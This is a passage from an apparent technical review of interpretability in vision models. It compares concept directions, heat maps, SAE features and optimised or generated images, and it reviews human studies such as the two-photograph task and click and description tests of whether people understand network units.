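Better training images can prevent the problem. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to make images that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present. A classifier trained on these images cannot use the road as a clue, because the road is the same with and without the pedestrian. This works only for concepts that a simulator can change on their own, and the resulting direction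 still needs testing on real photographs.

### The corner that only the heat map exposed

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the upper corner highlighted in the heat maps for "building" indicates whether there is sky, and so whether the scene is outdoors. They report that this was not easy to notice in the other kinds of picture.

Sky above a building looks normal in a photograph, so the top example images would not arouse suspicion. The search for optimised images rotated, rescaled and cropped the image at random, which would tend to average out a preference for one corner. A heat map can show such a preference because it keeps each contribution at its original position in the image.

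The classifier could single out a corner because it had a separate weight for each channel at every position in the grid. When the researchers gave each channel the same weight at every position, directions relied on the corner much less often, but some still did. Because of this, and because a true sky detector should highlight the whole sky, they suspect that padding, the border of zeros that a convolutional network adds around its grids, gives the corners distinctive activations. The heat map cannot show whether the direction responds to the sky or mainly to the position. Replacing the sky in the corner with a ceiling, and then with sky from another photograph, would test this.

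### Measuring the match with a name

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three ways to measure how well a direction matches its concept. Hard accuracy is the accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random image that does not contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the heat map's positive values that fall inside the concept's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the concept activation changes when they flip the image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background.

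The table gives average results for directions trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. "Shared weights" means that each channel has the same weight at every position.

| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% | 0.908 |
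| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% | 0.990 |
| Classifier, shared weights | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, shared weights | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, shared weights | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% | 0.993 |

With new backgrounds, the classifier's accuracy falls almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The segmentation-trained directions lose less accuracy and score highest, but their 61% is still poor. Some of the loss may come from ResNet50, since an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unlike its training photographs. Checking how often ResNet50 still recognises the pasted objects would help to separate this effect from a fault in the direction.

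The segmentation score is also low for every method. A map that highlighted all positions equally would score the fraction of the image the concept covers, so 23% would be good for a distant boat and bad for a building that fills the frame. The segmentation-trained directions have an advantage here too, because their training rewarded maps that match the concept's outline.

Robustness is harder to interpret. If editing the image changes its activation by Δz, the score is

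1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

For v = (1, 0) and Δz = (3, 4), the fraction is 3/5, so this image contributes a score of 0.4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular, so the fraction is usually tiny. This layer has more than 10,000 dimensions, and even with 10,000 a random direction would score about 0.99. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents its concept, although a low score shows that the edit affects that direction.

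The difference of means does worst on hard accuracy, which seems at odds with Pahde and colleagues' finding that it recovers the writing direction best. They had added the concept to their images artificially, so the images with and without it differed in little else. In ordinary photographs, the difference of means also includes whatever usually accompanies the concept. More data hardly helps, because if 99 of 100 photographs of cars contain a road, the one without a road barely changes the average. A classifier, however, can adjust its boundary to fit that photograph. Classifiers and segmentation-trained directions did improve with more training images.

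### Does the direction affect the output?

Most of these tests check whether the direction matches its name. If the pictures agree with each other, that is some indirect evidence that they match the direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a smaller test of the effect on the output, using the concept "dog".

They used TCAV, a method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The TCAV score is the fraction of dog photographs for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the probability of a given class. For ResNet50's dog breeds, the score was about 70%, compared with around 50% for most other classes. The "dog" direction therefore seems to influence the right outputs, but part of that influence could come from general animal features. Scores also rose for primates, though less with shared weights.

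The result depended on the layer. Several late layers showed no clear increase for dog breeds, even though concepts are usually easier to detect in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a general reason why a concept can be detectable without such an increase: a classifier may find information in the activations that later layers do not use.

Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar gap in small models that answer questions about images. Sometimes a linear classifier could read a concept from the activations, but the model still answered the question about it wrongly. Even a perfectly accurate heat map of the concept's direction would not explain the wrong answer.

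The direction used to detect a concept can differ from the one used to write it, so Doumanoglou and colleagues recommend testing influence with the writing direction and comparing its effect with that of random directions.

### Adding generated images to the comparison

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not include generator-based renderings, but other researchers have compared such renderings with some of the same kinds of picture. Gu and colleagues show two SAE features with nearly the same top-activating images and highlighted regions, but decoded images revealed that one feature controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

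In another example, the real images suggested that a feature was related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been related to the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white without changing its pose. The generated image is consistent with the real ones and narrows the interpretation.

The comparison by Szokalski and Modrzejewski is less reassuring. They used optimised images, dataset examples and steered images to visualise the same features inside a diffusion model. For feature 10331, the optimised images and dataset examples both showed human figures, but steering mostly produced a uniform grey-blue image. Steering was also uninformative for their other three main examples.

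The name "human figure" may still be right, because the feature could detect people without helping to draw them. The steering may also have been too strong to be informative. According to their formula, the researchers added the direction at 500 times the feature's highest activation in the training data, because most features had no visible effect at much lower strengths.

Bender and colleagues come closest to testing both the picture and its effect. They took SAE features from CLIP and a separate DINOv3-based classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. Browsing the top-activating images led to a prominent "trains" feature, which does not help explain the classifier's choice because both classes are parts of trains.

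They instead changed one feature at a time, within the range found in real images, and generated the resulting image. They counted a change as verified only if the real classifier's prediction changed and re-encoding the image showed that the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction.

The generated pairs also showed that some automatic names were inaccurate. A feature labelled "tracks" produced a view down the middle of a receding track rather than rails in general, and the classifier labelled even an empty track as a freight car. But these edits often rearranged the whole scene, so we cannot be sure that the view itself changed the classifier's answer.

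In a second task, the classifier had to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, and the researchers selected the training photographs so that it would rely on jets of water. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that changing the water-jet feature would flip 444 decisions. When the researchers generated the images, 109 decisions flipped, and 92 of those passed the re-encoding check. For a feature labelled "hertfordshire", the approximation predicted 309 flips, but only four passed both checks. Without generating the images, the researchers would have ranked this feature the second most influential.

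Re-encoding the picture cannot rule out other changes in it, and the features come from a different network than the classifier. Even a verified flip therefore shows that the classifier responds to the generated change, but not that it represents that change along a matching direction.

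## Which pictures help people understand a direction?

Researchers test what people learn from pictures of a direction by showing them the pictures and asking them to predict something about the model. The early experiments used single channels of convolutional networks, averaging each channel's activation over all positions in the image. Channels are more likely than SAE features to be polysemantic, so low scores in these experiments may be partly due to the channels rather than the pictures.

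### Which photograph activates the channel more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1. One photograph came from the top of the channel's ranking and the other from the bottom. Participants also saw reference images that activate the channel most and least. These were real photographs in some trials and images optimised with the 2017 Fourier method in others.

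Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimised images. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave the same result. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not. Photographs were still more helpful for channels chosen because their optimised images were unusually clear.

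The task gives photographs an advantage, however, because the reference photographs and the correct answer are both chosen from the images that activate a channel most strongly. Suppose the channel responds to dense grey fur and its top images all show koalas. The correct answer is then probably another koala, and a participant can pick it without knowing whether the channel responds to the fur or the animal. An optimised image of fur alone might show more accurately what the channel responds to, but it is harder to match with a photograph.

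### What happens when a square covers part of the image?

Optimised images are supposed to isolate what causes an activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different part of each with a plain square. One square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are visible.

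People were right 68% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no reference images. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with ordinary photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. The blurred photographs showed which part was important, much as a heat map does, but they helped no more than unaltered photographs.

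Rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast. People who saw the reference images were right only about five percentage points more often than either rule.

The test was rather coarse, because a 90-by-90-pixel square cannot cover an eye without covering much of the face. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, and accuracy was high for a few channels but close to chance for most. The experiment is good evidence that the optimised images of 2017 had no large advantage over photographs, but a finer test might detect a small one.

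Fel and colleagues used a version of this task to evaluate MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in an optimised image. In a first pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as in the 2021 study. Participants who saw no reference images were right in 83% of trials, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

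The main study had 191 participants, of whom 17 were excluded for scoring significantly below chance, leaving 174 in the analysis. Each person saw MACO images, MACO images with the transparency map, images from the 2017 method, or no reference images. MACO raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.5 without the transparency map and 2.0 with it. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without help, doubling the odds raises that to 75%. The two versions of MACO did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the transparency map helped. The 2017 method was not significantly better than no reference images.

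MACO was clearly better than the older method in this test, but participants saw no real photographs, so the results do not show that MACO matches or beats top-activating images. The pictures also represented output classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", which are easier to recognise than an unnamed direction in the middle of a network. A viewer who recognised the peacock only had to choose the copy that showed more of it.

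### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the two-photograph task to 767 units (channels or neurons) in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and the newer networks were no easier to understand than Inception-V1. Photographs again helped more than optimised images. Adversarial training made the optimised images of a ResNet-50 more helpful, but photographs were still far more helpful.

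These scores depended on using the most extreme photographs in the dataset as the two options. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme options, taking the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, a level that only one photograph in a hundred exceeds. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimised images. Units that were easy to understand in the first test were not reliably easy in the second.

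People who have seen what activates a unit most can predict its strongest responses much better than its ordinary ones. This may be because weaker activations have a different cause. The researchers consider this unlikely because the distribution of activations falls smoothly, without a separate peak at high values. But a smooth distribution does not rule out a second concept whose activations overlap with those of the first.

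### Replacing the human judges

Testing people is expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a program that does the two-photograph task instead. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones.

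Suppose the correct option has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.30. For the wrong option, the averages are 0.35 and 0.40, a difference of −0.05. The correct option leads by 0.35, which the program converts into a probability of choosing correctly. A lead of zero gives 50%. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such tasks.

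The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Each unit's human accuracy was noisy because it came from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. They also had the program pick the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest from those nobody had tested, then ran the task with 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones.

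The program compares whole images and has no information about which property activates the unit. Yet it predicts human accuracy very well, which suggests that people may also mostly be judging whether the images look alike. If so, people could score highly without knowing whether the unit responds to koalas or to grey fur. Even a network with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

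The program let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. A small comparison found no systematic difference in score between one layer's original units and the features of two kinds of SAE. A difference in scoring methods may explain why Pach and colleagues found a large advantage for SAE features. Their MonoSemanticity score is higher for features that are inactive on most images, while the program uses only the two ends of the ranking.

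### Choosing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can succeed at the two-photograph task without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating references show corn and one of the options also shows corn, the other option is probably correct, and a participant can choose it knowing only that the unit is not a corn detector.

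To measure the effect of elimination, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. Those photographs give little information about what activates a unit, so without elimination, people should have been right about half the time. They were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

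The 2023 study reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look easier to understand. Subtracting the new baselines of 60% and 53.6% leaves gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But dividing each gain by the largest gain possible above that model's baseline makes the two almost equal, at 23/40 ≈ 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 ≈ 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The experiment shows that the baseline differs between models, but it is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

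It also does not refute the main result of the 2020 study. In one condition, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not rule out an option by comparing it with weakly activating images. They were still right more often with a photograph (73%) than with an optimised image (65%).

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. They studied SAE features from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are general-purpose encoders similar in size to ViT-B.

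To choose comparable features, they used the same 559 photographs of varied subjects for every model and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations. For each photograph, they selected the three SAE features that contributed most to the prediction. They left out features that were active on more than 10% of patches. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Because the features were selected this way, the results describe features that matter for classification rather than a random sample.

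For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and a RISE heat map for each photograph. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Success at this task is called localizability. Another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The quality of the descriptions is called semanticity. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

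The score for a click depends on the new photograph's own RISE heat map, which participants did not see. Let p be the fraction of the map's pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and let m be the same fraction for the map's average brightness. The score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) if p is at least m, and
s = 0.5 × p / m if p is below m.

A click on the brightest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5. Suppose a click lands at percentile 0.9 and the average brightness is at percentile 0.6. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click at percentile 0.3 in the same map scores 0.25.

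Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.45 in this example. A map with one small bright spot has a higher m, because most of its pixels are darker than average. If m is 0.8, random clicks average 0.35. A score slightly below 0.5 can therefore be better than random clicking.

The descriptions are scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the photographs. It is the average cosine similarity, computed with CLIP, between the description and a small crop of each photograph around the brightest point of its heat map. Using crops favours precise descriptions. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" 0.261, but the two tied with whole photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions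 of the same feature are, using a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

### Results for the six models

The table gives median scores for clicks (out of 100) and descriptions, and average confidence. The second column of click scores comes from a check in which the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from HSIC, another masking method.

| Model | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
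|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four general-purpose models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Its lead in the click task depends partly on the heat-map method. It was 6.4 points ahead of DINOv3 with RISE but only 1.4 points ahead with HSIC, and ViT-S fell from second place with RISE to fourth with HSIC. DINOv2 and SigLIP came last with both methods, so the evidence that their features are less understandable is stronger than the same evidence for DINOv3 and CLIP.

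People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 ranked last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. This matters for studies that only ask people whether a feature makes sense, such as the FaCT rating study and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), in which 16 participants answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether features were interpretable.

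### Are local features easier to understand?

Colin and colleagues found that models whose features are active in small areas had higher scores. They measured the concentration of each heat map with

H = (√n − sum / length) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels, "sum" is the total of their values and "length" is the length of the vector they form. For a map of four pixels with values (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 4 and the length is 2, so H = 0. For (3, 4, 0, 0), they are 7 and 5, so H = 0.6. If only one pixel is active, H = 1.

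Across the six models, average concentration correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, since a small bright area gives a viewer more specific information than a glow over half the photograph. The way clicks were scored does not explain the result, because random clicks score lower on concentrated maps. But RISE supplied the measure of concentration, the heat maps that people studied and the standard for their clicks. If RISE produces blurrier maps for some models, that would degrade all three.

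Six models is also a small sample, and concentration may be correlated with some other difference between them. Models whose measures of similarity between broad categories matched people's judgements also scored higher, with correlations of about 0.85. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found, across individual units, no reliable relationship between how localised a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. They used a different task and ordinary units instead of SAE features, so both results may be right. The effect of locality still needs testing on features within one model.

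The small number of models also weakens the claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlations between the three human scores and ImageNet accuracy were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48. None was statistically significant, but with six models, only a very strong correlation would reach significance. The results are compatible with the negative relationship seen across 835 networks using the automated measure.

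### What the clicks and descriptions leave out

Colin and colleagues selected features that matter for classifying a photograph, and many of them are probably active on its main object. Someone who always clicks on the main object could therefore score well without looking at the pictures or understanding the feature. The experiment had no group that clicked without seeing the pictures, so it is unclear how much of a score of 80 comes from them.

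A description can also score well when it is wrong. In the grey-fur example, CLIP would rate "koala" as plausible, and people who all wrote "koala" would agree with each other. Scoring the descriptions with six other models gave broadly similar results, but those models would also rate "koala" as plausible.

Colin and colleagues say there is currently no reliable way to test a free-text description directly against these encoders. Ferrando and colleagues generated images from a language model's descriptions, and doing the same with people's descriptions would come close to a direct test. It could show whether koalas without visible fur still activate the feature, provided the generator can draw them.

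Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to predict the activations themselves, which removed the need for an outside judge. Participants named an SAE feature from five photographs, then rated its activation as low, medium or high in 16 regions of each of ten more photographs. This tests whether they know both where the feature is active and how strongly. The test is slow, taking the 21 participants an average of 25 minutes for two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

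Colin and colleagues' study cannot show which kind of picture helped, because every participant saw the optimised image, the photographs and the heat maps together. A participant may have relied on the photographs and ignored the rest. The differences in the table are between models, not between kinds of picture. To compare the kinds, the researchers would have to show each one to a different group, using the same features.

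### Do generated images help people?

We found no controlled experiment comparing how well people understand a concept direction from generated images and from real images. Gu and colleagues found that adding decoded images usually helped a language model slightly, but the benefit for people may be larger or smaller.

The closest experiment with people is about a classifier's decision. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of computer-drawn animal made of blocks. The two kinds differ in leg position, but the researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the class. Participants had to work out which attributes affected the network's decisions.

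The network was invertible, which means that every activation vector corresponds to exactly one image and the network can compute that image without a separate decoder. To make a generated image, the researchers moved an animal's activation vector z along the direction w that the network uses to decide, then inverted the result:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

Here φ⁻¹ turns activations back into pixels and α sets the size of the step. The step changes the classifier's score by α‖w‖². If w = (3, 4) and α = 0.2, the score rises by 0.2 × 25 = 5. This is the same procedure as steering an embedding and then decoding it, but without the risk that a decoder adds details that weren't in the embedding.

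Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays. The first was a grid of animals sorted by the network's score, the second showed generated images along w, and the third showed automatically discovered concepts as example images with highlighted regions. People did worse with the concepts than with the grid. They did about as well overall with the generated images as with the grid, and they identified some attributes more accurately with the generated images.

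The concepts were at a disadvantage because even the five that the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the network's score (between 0.21 and 0.34), so people could learn little about the decision from an accurate picture of one. The result for generated images is more informative, because they were no better overall than a simple grid even with exact inversion. However, the block animals differ in only a few ways, and the researchers could change most attributes independently. Generated images that change only one attribute might help more with real photographs, where attributes often occur together.

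Generated images have helped people with a different task, predicting how well a model would answer questions about images. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021), participants did better at this after seeing edited versions of an image than after seeing random examples or none, and edits made by a generative model also helped. But people can learn when a model is likely to fail without learning what any direction inside it represents.
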